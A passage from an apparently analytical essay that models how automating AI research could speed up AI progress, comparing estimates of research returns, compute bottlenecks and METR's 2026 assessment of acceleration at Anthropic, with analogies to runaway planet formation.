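If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4 again, but AI now does all the research, then doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. This increases the percentage rate at which efficiency grows by 52%, but the remaining ideas are harder to find, which reduces that rate by 24%. The combined effect is a growth rate about 15% higher, so each doubling takes 87% as long as the one before.

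Swapping the two numbers gives λ = 0.4 and β = 0.6, so r is 0.67 and p is 0.8. A doubling of efficiency now speeds up progress by 32% through extra labour but slows it by 34% because new ideas become harder to find. Overall, the pace falls by about 13%, so each doubling takes 15% longer than the last.

The table shows how long each loop would take if the first doubling took 4.5 months, about the current doubling time for training efficiency.

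| Gain in efficiency | Years with p = 1.2 | Years with p = 1 | Years with p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 32 times | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 times | 2.2 | 3.7 | 7.6 |
| 1 million times | 2.7 | 7.5 | 38 |
| 1 trillion times | 2.9 | 15 | 640 |

The two loops diverge widely in the long run, but the times they take to reach the first 32-fold gain differ by only about a year. Even the fading loop would bring a great deal of progress in that period. Crossing the threshold matters most if software can still improve by many orders of magnitude.

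### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r from past progress by comparing how fast efficiency grew with how fast research effort grew. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, collected efficiency trends from several fields. Efficiency doubled every 9 to 16 months in image recognition and about every 8 months in language model training, while some game-playing systems improved much faster. For AI software overall, they estimated that efficiency doubles about every 6 months. They judged that this is probably faster than the growth in the number of researchers, which would put r above 1.

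Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r more formally. They used the number of papers in each of three subfields as a proxy for research effort, took efficiency growth from earlier studies, and found the values of λ and β that best fit both. Their central estimates of r ranged from about 1.2 to 1.9.

Tadepalli compares these results with others, including an estimate for computer vision by Davidson and Houlden (2025) and one for chess programs by Erdil and colleagues (2024). Tadepalli's figure is the only one in the table based mainly on how efficiently models run, which determines how many AI researchers a given number of chips can support.

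| Field | Central estimate of r | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Davidson and Houlden |
| Several fields | none given | 1–4 | Eth and Davidson |
| Running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Tadepalli |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Erdil and colleagues |

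Ho and Whitfill's third subfield is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Its 90% range is 0.38 to 2.71. Of their subfields, only language models have a range entirely above 1.

The paper counts are a weak measure of effort. For example, language models use residual connections, a technique that drew heavily on computer vision research, which a count of language papers leaves out. Ho and Whitfill therefore also used OpenAI's spending on computing power and its staff numbers from 2022 to 2025. By these figures, research inputs grew slightly faster than efficiency, which gives an r of about 0.96. They also warn that if experiments need more chips as well as more labour, a fixed stock of chips could cut the strength of the loop to about a third, leaving all their estimates below 1.

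Efficiency growth is hard to measure too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists estimates for language models that range from 1.5-fold a year for training small models to tenfold a year for all software improvements together. If research inputs triple each year, as the paper assumes, r is about 0.4 for the lowest estimate and about 2.1 for the highest. The paper's own calculation uses threefold efficiency growth, which makes r exactly 1.

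Chan and colleagues describe several reasons that estimates of r could be too high or too low. The estimates come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, and some of the best algorithms help mainly in large training runs, so r could be lower than estimated if the number of chips were fixed. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as better tools for the model to use, and including them would raise r.

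Measuring AI research labour by the number of researchers also ignores how able each researcher is. Ho and Whitfill remark that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, an early language model, would have little effect on the world. If research depends on a few exceptional ideas, making each AI researcher more able could matter more than adding copies, and r would understate the loop's strength. Nobody has good data on how much research a more intelligent system would do.

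*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that the returns may be high enough for a runaway but that the evidence is inconclusive. It also cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a median probability of 20% to explosive growth within two years of AI matching human abilities. The estimates of r also make a runaway plausible, but most of their ranges include 1, so we can't tell from them which side of the threshold AI research is on.

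### How soon the pace could rise tenfold

Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's results to estimate how fast progress would accelerate after full automation. Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so p is 1.39. Each doubling of efficiency raises the pace by about 31%, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. After about 8.5 doublings, the pace is ten times as fast. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the pace reaches that level after roughly 17 months, and a year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

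When the pace has risen tenfold, at about 17 months, only a tenth of the original time to blow-up remains, so the equation would reach infinity about two months later. Some other limit would have to take over before then.

The λ of 1.40 is a problem because it means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace, while duplicated effort should make the pace less than double. Ho and Whitfill themselves call such values unrealistic, but they hope that the ratio r is still about right even if λ and β individually are not.

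However, the time to a tenfold pace depends on λ and β separately. If r stays at 1.39 but λ is 1, the highest value that duplication allows, reaching it takes about 23 months instead of 17. If λ is 0.6, it takes 37 months. The 1.5-year estimate is therefore probably too short for a loop that starts at today's pace.

It could also be too long because the calculation starts at today's pace, whereas full automation would probably bring a sudden increase in research labour. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, assuming that expert-level AI takes about as much computing power to run as current models. By comparison, the leading companies employ thousands of human researchers.

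### Using millions of researchers at once

If automation multiplies research labour by 1,000 and λ is 0.6, progress immediately becomes about 63 times faster under Jones's equation, and efficiency doubles in roughly two days. With λ at 0.4, where the loop fades, progress would still speed up about sixteenfold, and efficiency would have to grow about a millionfold before the pace fell back to its starting level. If these numbers were right, the initial jump would matter more over the following years than whether r was above or below 1.

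The equation is not reliable for such a large jump. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that the equation assumes any number of researchers can work usefully at the same time. In his example, a robot factory cannot double its productivity in ten minutes, however many engineers it adds, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. Many AI experiments similarly depend on the results of earlier ones.

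Trammell adds another input, the technology for dividing up research and combining the results. Software that coordinates teams of AI agents is an example. If this technology improves at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, the standard result still holds. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than AI technology in general, a runaway still happens but takes longer. If it improves only enough to support exponential growth, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

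In this version of the model, an r below 1 still rules out a runaway on fixed inputs, but an r above 1 no longer guarantees one. Trammell notes that researchers have barely studied how quickly the coordinating technology improves. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem and measuring how much they achieve in a fixed time.

### When AI can do only part of the research

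For a long period, AI will probably do some of the tasks in AI research while people do the rest. How much this weakens the loop depends on how easily more AI labour can make up for a shortage of human labour.

One common assumption is that total research effort rises by the same percentage each time AI labour doubles, however much of it there already is. If AI does a share s of the tasks, a doubling of AI labour then multiplies research effort by 2^s. The growth exponent becomes

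p = 1 + sλ − β

and growth runs away only if s is larger than 1/r. With an r of 1.5, AI would have to do two thirds of the research. With Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07, it would have to do about 93%, and with an r below 1 even full automation would not be enough.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* expresses a similar threshold in terms of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is easier to observe. The index combines many tests of AI models, and a doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If r is 1, each doubling of efficiency must also double research productivity to keep the loop going, so each point must raise productivity by about 15%. The paper roughly estimates the actual figure at 9%, though it appears to be rising.

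These thresholds cover software alone. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a whole economy in which AI also improves chips and other technologies, and the extra output pays for more computing power. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by the same four economists, reports that under these conditions, automating just 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough for runaway growth. Automating a task in chip research contributes about ten times as much as automating one in ordinary production. In one simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere leads to a blow-up within six years.

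Davidson and colleagues caution that an economy just past the threshold could take many decades to reach the blow-up, so the 13% figure doesn't imply a sudden runaway. The figure also depends on assuming that a given percentage increase in AI labour always raises output by the same percentage, so that tasks only people can do never become a bottleneck.

Under the opposite assumption, the tasks AI can't do become a bottleneck. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution σ, which measures how easily one input replaces another. If σ is below 1, human labour limits total research effort even when AI labour is free and unlimited. The table uses a formula from Tadepalli's model to show the maximum effort as a multiple of what the same people could do without AI.

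| Share of tasks AI can do | Maximum effort if σ = 0 (no substitution) | Maximum effort if σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 6 |
| 90% | 10 | 370 |
| 99% | 100 | 130,000 |

When AI can do half the tasks, even infinitely fast AI multiplies research effort by only two to six. This maximum rises steeply as AI becomes able to do the last remaining tasks, especially at the higher value of σ, which Tadepalli uses as a baseline.

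Charles Jones now emphasises these bottlenecks himself. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he observes that computers can invert matrices at great speed while people still decide which matrix to invert. He argues that economic growth will not accelerate until AI has taken over the vast majority of such weak links. Davidson and colleagues agree that bottlenecks are important but find that a runaway can still happen if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. They and Jones therefore disagree largely about how fast the remaining human tasks will disappear.

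Tadepalli tries to measure this. In Tadepalli's model, a runaway needs both efficiency returns and capability returns to be above 1. Efficiency returns, which play the same role as r, determine how fast the AI workforce grows. Capability returns determine how fast the limit set by human-only tasks rises.

Tadepalli estimates capability returns using data from the research organisation METR. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and tracks the longest tasks that AI can complete about half the time. On METR's collection of software and research tasks, that length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli assumes that longer tasks are harder for AI and that research work has the same mix of task lengths as METR's collection. Under these assumptions, each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human work.

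This gives capability returns of 3.45, well above the threshold, and efficiency returns of only 1.07. When Tadepalli varied all the inputs within plausible ranges, both returns were above 1 in 49% of cases, and efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of a runaway. The more useful result is that hard-to-automate tasks seem less likely than slow efficiency gains to prevent one. But this depends on task length being a good guide to what AI can't do, and people might still have to do some short tasks for a long time if those tasks require unusually good judgement.

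Uneven automation could also produce a runaway that soon ends. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers AI that is good at improving one part of the training process and poor at improving another. If the two parts use equal amounts of computing power, reducing the first part's use to almost nothing only halves the total. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall, unless AI became good at improving the second part too.

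### How this threshold differs from a critical core mass

A planet can reach its threshold just by growing, because its growth exponent rises from about −1 to 3 as its envelope gets heavier. By contrast, the exponent in the basic model of automated AI research is the same at every level of efficiency, so a loop with an r of 0.67 would keep slowing down however efficient the AI became.

AI crosses its threshold when the returns to research are high enough and AI does enough of the work. The share of automated tasks is the closest equivalent to a critical mass, because better AI can do more tasks, which moves it toward the threshold. But automation can take AI past the threshold only if r is above 1, or if the loops through chips and the wider economy make up the shortfall. A planet has no equivalent condition, since a core of any mass would eventually run away given unlimited time and no solids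 falling in.

The exponents differ as much as the thresholds. The table compares a cooling-limited planet with two versions of the AI loop. The last column is based on an assumed first doubling time of 4.5 months in all three cases.

| Growth law | Time to blow-up left after each doubling | Increase in pace after tenfold growth | Months to blow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planet, p = 3 | 25% | 100 times | 6 |
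| AI with the averages used by Chan and colleagues, p = 1.39 | 76% | 2.5 times | 19 |
| AI with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, p = 1.2 | 87% | 1.6 times | 35 |

In the low-dust simulation of Jupiter, the planet grew about tenfold during the runaway, from 33 to 317 Earth masses. An AI loop with p = 1.2 would speed up by only about 60% over a tenfold gain in efficiency, which would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary good year.

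An AI runaway of this kind would therefore be much more drawn out than a planet's and would need far more room to grow before it became dramatic. At p = 1.2, the pace rises tenfold only after efficiency has improved 100,000-fold, whereas a planet with p = 3 speeds up tenfold by the time its mass has a little more than tripled. Forethought roughly estimates a gap of about 100,000-fold between human-level AI and the efficiency of human learning. If software could improve no further than that, the pace would stop rising at around ten times its starting value.

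## How much AI has sped up AI research so far

A giant planet forms slowly for a long time before its runaway growth begins, and AI research may recently have left a similar slow phase. The best evidence comes from inside one company, Anthropic, where models seem to be improving about twice as fast as they did before October 2025. AI is probably the main reason. Nobody can tell yet whether the pace will stay at this higher level or keep rising.

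### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a small METR team examined internal records at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the results. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. The data included scores for unreleased models, which the team did not try itself.

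Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to grade. Bot Mutiny adds that METR would not have been surprised by a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that this interval is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's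 earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

The index alone therefore doesn't establish a doubling. METR also relied on other internal data, but Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report. It removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers move faster. Readers have to take the figure of 2 largely on trust, as a judgement based partly on unpublished evidence. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which counts in the figure's favour.

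A single unusually good model could also make the trend look steeper. Mythos, Anthropic's largest family of models, scored well above its predecessors, and Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could fit a one-time jump with no change in the underlying pace. The unreleased models that followed don't fit that explanation, and adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. In *dprkay's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew the chart and found that a jump at Mythos fits the data quite well if the slope afterwards is also 1.63 times as steep as before, which would still be an acceleration, though a smaller one.

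METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably had a large effect in late 2025, and one researcher told the team that hiring was probably the biggest of these. For October 2026, METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If the pace has doubled, AI has added about 80% of the old pace and everything else about 20%. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff disagree about AI's share.

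METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) lists computing power and data among the possible bottlenecks. Anthropic redacted the details of this analysis too. The finding also covers only a year, so it doesn't rule out a later bottleneck. Similarly, a planet whose growth depends on cooling doesn't run short of gas until well into its runaway.

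### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes its two conditions. First, capabilities must be improving, or Anthropic must expect them to improve, at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research. Second, the cause must plausibly be AI doing the research, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

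In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version of the report put the central estimate just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators, according to Brinsa. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

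By early November, Anthropic had said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it. The uncertainty in the measurements is much larger than the difference between 1.97 and 2, so the data can't show exactly when the threshold is crossed.

### How much of the work AI does

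Anthropic also tries to measure automation directly, and its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public should be able to follow such figures. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work records and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated the work was.

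AI led about 26% of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading here means doing most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervise. More than 90% of the work involved at least close collaboration with AI, but AI did none of the measured work entirely on its own.

That is a very fast rise, although a company's model rating its own contribution is not ideal evidence. AI's share is also still well below the two thirds of research it would need to do for a loop with returns to research effort of 1.5 to run away. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of a curve that was barely above zero in February. In it, Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes near full automation by the end of that year.

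Other measures give larger numbers but are further removed from progress in AI:

- **Hours worked.** By August 2026, the hours worked by interactive AI agents outnumbered employees' hours by 6 to 1, as Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found.
- **Code written.** Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives an eightfold increase in lines of code per engineer per day by the second quarter of 2026. The company calls this almost certainly an overstatement of the real gain.
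- **Staff opinion.** In informal polls in October, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

Employees can see a twelvefold gain in their own work while the company's pace only doubles, because much of research is waiting and checking. An engineer who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce, and identified human attention as the bottleneck.

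Experiments with a comparison group would give better evidence, but they have become hard to run. METR found in early 2025 that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by 20%. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that more developers declined to join a follow-up that began in August 2025, because they didn't want to work without AI. Those developers probably included the people who gained most from AI, so the measured speed-up was probably too low.

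In May, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report for its small sample and the way it framed its questions. METR also warned that research could accelerate substantially before AI had automated all of it, which seems to have happened since.

### Cotra's extrapolation

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra estimates how much in three steps:

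1. Capabilities depend on training compute and on better algorithms. If faster growth in compute isn't the cause, algorithms have to account for the whole increase, which means improving about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses 2 to 3.
2. Better algorithms require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important, progress rises with the square root of labour. Labour must then have increased 4 to 9 times.
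3. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so labour has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. After several months of this, the estimate becomes about 10 times.

The result is close to the 12 in the staff polls, though both numbers are very uncertain. Cotra compares it to every researcher living through ten working days for each day that passes in the outside world, which is different from each researcher gaining nine colleagues.

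Anthropic staff had earlier reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* judged this very unlikely if it meant that AI was as valuable as getting four hours of work from every technical employee in each hour. METR's later result makes large gains more believable, but Cotra deduced the figure of 10 from the doubled pace, so it isn't separate evidence that the pace doubled.

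Cotra asks what happens if the acceleration compounds, with better models speeding up the researchers who build the next ones. A naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year. The extrapolation assumes that AI keeps adding to research labour fast enough and that labour can keep making up for a shortage of chips to run experiments.

The range of 2.5 to 3 in the first step is consistent with compute having supplied a third to a half of past progress. On that basis, doubling the pace again, to four times its old level, would require algorithms to improve 5.5 to 7 times as fast as they originally did. That would take about five times as much labour as the first doubling, before accounting for new ideas becoming harder to find. AI labour could conceivably grow that much in a year, but only if most of the work no longer has to wait for people.

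### Naam's case for diminishing returns

In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (Naam, 2026), published in September 2026, the technology writer Ramez Naam argued that the feedback loop is much too weak for a runaway. He accepted that AI already helps to improve itself, but estimated that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger even to sustain itself. He said developers have needed exponentially more resources to keep up the same pace because ideas get harder to find, so better AI might be needed just to prevent a slowdown. He also argued that real research is harder than benchmarks and that the data showed no runaway acceleration.

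METR's assessment, published less than six weeks later, weakens that last point. A doubled pace is a clear acceleration, though not a runaway, and part of the evidence for it came from models that outsiders couldn't see in September. The assessment weakens the argument about diminishing returns much less. Cotra's calculation also includes diminishing returns, and they are steep if ten times the labour gives only twice the progress.

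The size of Naam's shortfall is harder to accept. Most of the central estimates of returns to research effort in the previous section are near or above 1, the level at which a fully automated loop sustains itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* finds that today's partly automated loop is too weak to sustain itself, but by less than a factor of two.

Naam acknowledges that he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. Noah Smith, the economist who published Naam's essay on his blog, is agnostic. He says the case rests on many assumptions, and he expects AI to become strongly superhuman in most areas soon, with or without an explosion.

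### Lambert's "lossy self-improvement"

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert had made a different argument in March, in *Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026). He argued that a runaway requires models that can keep improving themselves, gains that get bigger with each generation, and a loop that doesn't lose efficiency as it runs. He expects friction to break all three conditions. Adding more agents and compute to a problem brings more repetition and waste, and the systems become more complex and harder to improve.

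His first example of friction is that the research that AI can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on test data. But a model with a lower error isn't always more useful, and the best researchers are valuable because they can make many ideas work together in one model.

Some of the most impressive results fit this description. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a project in which nine Claude agents closed 97% of a performance gap in an AI safety task, while two human researchers closed 23% of it in a week. The task had a clear score to improve, so Lambert would expect agents to do well on it.

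The doubled pace applies to well-specified tasks, the kind that Lambert thinks AI can speed up, so a test of research judgement is better evidence against his view. The Next Web reports that Claude's choice of the next step at difficult points in real projects matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. METR's failure to find bottlenecks also suggests that friction had not yet become severe by October. But according to Chan and Huamani, METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers saw "signs of life".

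Lambert predicted that progress would look more linear than exponential in hindsight, but this depends on how progress is measured. Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the capabilities index, so a straight line on the index is exponential growth in efficiency. He also expected a year or more of rapid progress at first, so his view is compatible with a higher but steady pace, but not with one that keeps rising.

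### A higher pace or a rising one

If better tools have sped researchers up only once, progress should settle at its new rate, with no date at which it becomes infinite. In a runaway, the rate would keep climbing, and it would have doubled by the halfway point to blow-up, whatever the value of p. If that doubling took a year, the equation would reach infinity about a year later, which is roughly what Cotra's naive extrapolation implies.

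The two cases are hard to distinguish at first. dprkay estimates that Anthropic's index has recently risen by about 29 points a year. The table starts from that rate and shows how many points Anthropic would gain if each doubling of efficiency lowered the pace by 13%, left it unchanged or raised it by 15%, as in the loops of the previous section.

| Months from now | Fading (p = 0.8) | Steady (p = 1) | Runaway (p = 1.2) |
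|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.5 | 7.3 | 8.2 |
| 6 | 12 | 15 | 19 |
| 9 | 17 | 22 | 36 |
| 12 | 21 | 29 | 73 |

After three months, the fading loop and the runaway differ by only 1.7 points, about the gap dprkay noticed between pairs of models that appear to be versions of the same one. After a year, the difference would be unmistakable. The real curves would probably separate more slowly, because larger training runs also raise the index, independently of the loop.

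Any date astronomers choose for the start of a planet's runaway growth is partly a convention, because the inflow of gas rises continuously. The same is true of October 2025 as the starting date for Anthropic. A planet's growth also looks most dramatic compared with the slowest part of its slow phase. Similarly, Brinsa notes that Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a time before late 2025, which could exaggerate the later increase.

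For a planet, the uncertainty soon disappears because its runaway growth is much steeper than an AI feedback loop's would be. In AI, a second doubling of the pace would be much stronger evidence of a runaway than the first. If the first took a year and the exponent stayed the same, the second should take about six months. If Anthropic's models are still improving at only about twice the old rate in mid-2027, a one-off speed-up would be the better explanation, unless the company had deliberately slowed down.

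## Whether computing power is the limit

Eth and Davidson note that sceptics of an intelligence explosion often cite limited hardware. No company can quickly get many times more chips than it has. Whether a chip shortage would end runaway growth depends on how fast the supply grows, but even more on how much research a given number of chips allows.

### The stock of chips and its growth

Epoch AI, a research group, counts the world's AI chips in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. The total passed 15 million in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, and the chips needed over 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City uses.

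Luke Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that that stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) mention signs of a further slowdown in *The Epoch Brief*, but these are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

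If sales grow 2.5-fold every year, about 60% of the world's AI computing power is less than a year old. Even if factories stopped expanding and sales stayed at their present level, the stock would almost double in the next year, ignoring worn-out chips, and then gain the same amount every year after that. At the current growth rate, it would increase by nearly 60% during a six-month takeoff. Treating the stock as fixed is a simplification, but a reasonable one over a few months.

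Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, because newer chips run finished models better than their raw speed suggests. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimates an upper bound of nearly 2 billion agents that could soon exist if they run on cheap models. Such agents would probably be too weak for frontier research, but the supply of automated workers is growing faster than the raw computing power they would need for experiments.

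A single company's computing power can grow faster than the world supply, but not indefinitely. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending on computing is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. A developer that started with a tenth of the world's chips and quadrupled its stock each year, while the world total grew 2.5-fold, would own all of them in about five years. Serving customers also requires these chips, and Jaime Sevilla finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

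### Why research needs experiments

To test an idea for training AI models, researchers train one model with the change and one without, then compare the results. They may repeat the test to rule out chance, and run it on models of several sizes to see whether the gain persists in larger ones.

Patel and Han (2026) ran experiments of this kind in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They took published training recipes and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on different combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. Training one of today's leading models takes roughly 10²⁶, about ten million times as many.

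Developers therefore can't test every idea at full size. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) cites a news report that in 2024 OpenAI spent a third as much on computing for research as on training. That budget would not have paid for one test that required a full-size training run, but it would have paid for more than 300 tests at a thousandth of the size, if runs that small were informative enough.

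AI researchers could make up for some of this shortage by planning each experiment more carefully or discarding weak ideas without testing them. But thinking may be a poor replacement for testing, since many ideas that seem promising fail when tested. The elasticity of substitution σ, which earlier described how easily AI labour replaces human labour, here describes how easily research labour of either kind replaces computing power for experiments.

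### What fixed computing power does to research effort

Economists often combine two inputs with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is the effective research effort, K is the computing power for experiments, and L is the research labour. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much computing power matters. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

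The table keeps K fixed at 1, sets γ to 0.5, and shows how much research effort results from more and more labour.

| Research labour | Effort if σ = 2 | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 0.9 | Effort if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 270 | 32 | 17 | 2.0 |
| 1 million | 250,000 | 1,000 | 88 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | 512 | 2 |

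Fixed computing power puts a ceiling on effort only if σ is below 1. The ceiling is K × γ^(−σ/(1−σ)) and rises very steeply as σ approaches 1. With σ at 0.5, a million times as much labour only doubles the effort. With σ at 0.9, effort can still grow about 500-fold, so a bottleneck can exist and still hardly matter during a takeoff. When σ is 0, effort depends only on the scarcer input. Planet modellers use the same rule when they calculate several limits on a planet's growth and apply the lowest.

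Whitfill and Wu put this function into the feedback loop by assuming that AI does all the research and that better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers. They work out the conditions for runaway growth in efficiency with a fixed supply of chips. As before, λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find.

| σ | Condition for a runaway | Long-run growth exponent p if λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 and γ = 0.5 |
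|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ > β | 1.2 |
| Exactly 1 | (1 − γ)λ > β | 0.9 |
| Below 1 | β < 0 | 0.6 |

The same loop therefore runs away in the first row and fades in the other two. The condition in the last row is hard to meet, because a negative β means each discovery makes the next one easier. A fixed team of human researchers could then produce an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

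These results hold for a fixed number of chips. If σ is below 1 but the supply of chips keeps growing, research effort eventually grows in step with it, and efficiency grows r times as fast, where r is the returns to research effort. With chips doubling every nine months and an r of 1.5, efficiency would double every six months. Together, more chips and better software would then raise effective compute about tenfold a year, which is the recent rate that Forethought quotes. In that case, a shortage of computing power would prevent a runaway but leave AI improving about as fast as it has in recent years. A planet limited by the flow of gas through its disk is in a similar position, but that flow doesn't grow as fast as the supply of chips.

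This calculation assumes that more chips allow more useful experiments. If each experiment also has to get bigger, they may not.

### Two estimates of σ that disagree

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from how AI companies have spent their money. Between 2014 and 2024, computing became far cheaper relative to researchers' salaries. If computing can easily replace labour, companies should have responded by buying much more computing per employee. If the two work only in fixed proportions, the price change should have made little difference. Assuming that companies keep their costs as low as possible, σ is the slope in

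ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/c) + constant

where H is the number of employees, w their wage and c the price of a unit of computing. With a σ of 2, a tenfold fall in the relative price of computing would lead companies to use a hundred times as much per employee. With a σ of 0.5, they would use about three times as much.

The data consist of 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Staff numbers came from a business database and included people who don't do research. Wages came partly from financial statements and partly from job advertisements and salary websites, and computing prices came from chip rental rates. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, the ratio in the news report about OpenAI.

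They fitted two versions of the model. In the baseline version, research depends on the total computing power available for experiments. In the other, it depends on the number of experiments near the scale of the company's largest models, which is

E = x × (research computing ÷ training computing)

Here x is how much smaller an experiment can be than a full training run and still be informative. If training runs grow tenfold and x stays the same, each useful experiment needs ten times as much computing.

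| Version | Estimate of σ | Standard error, allowing for errors in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Total computing power | 2.58 | 0.66 |
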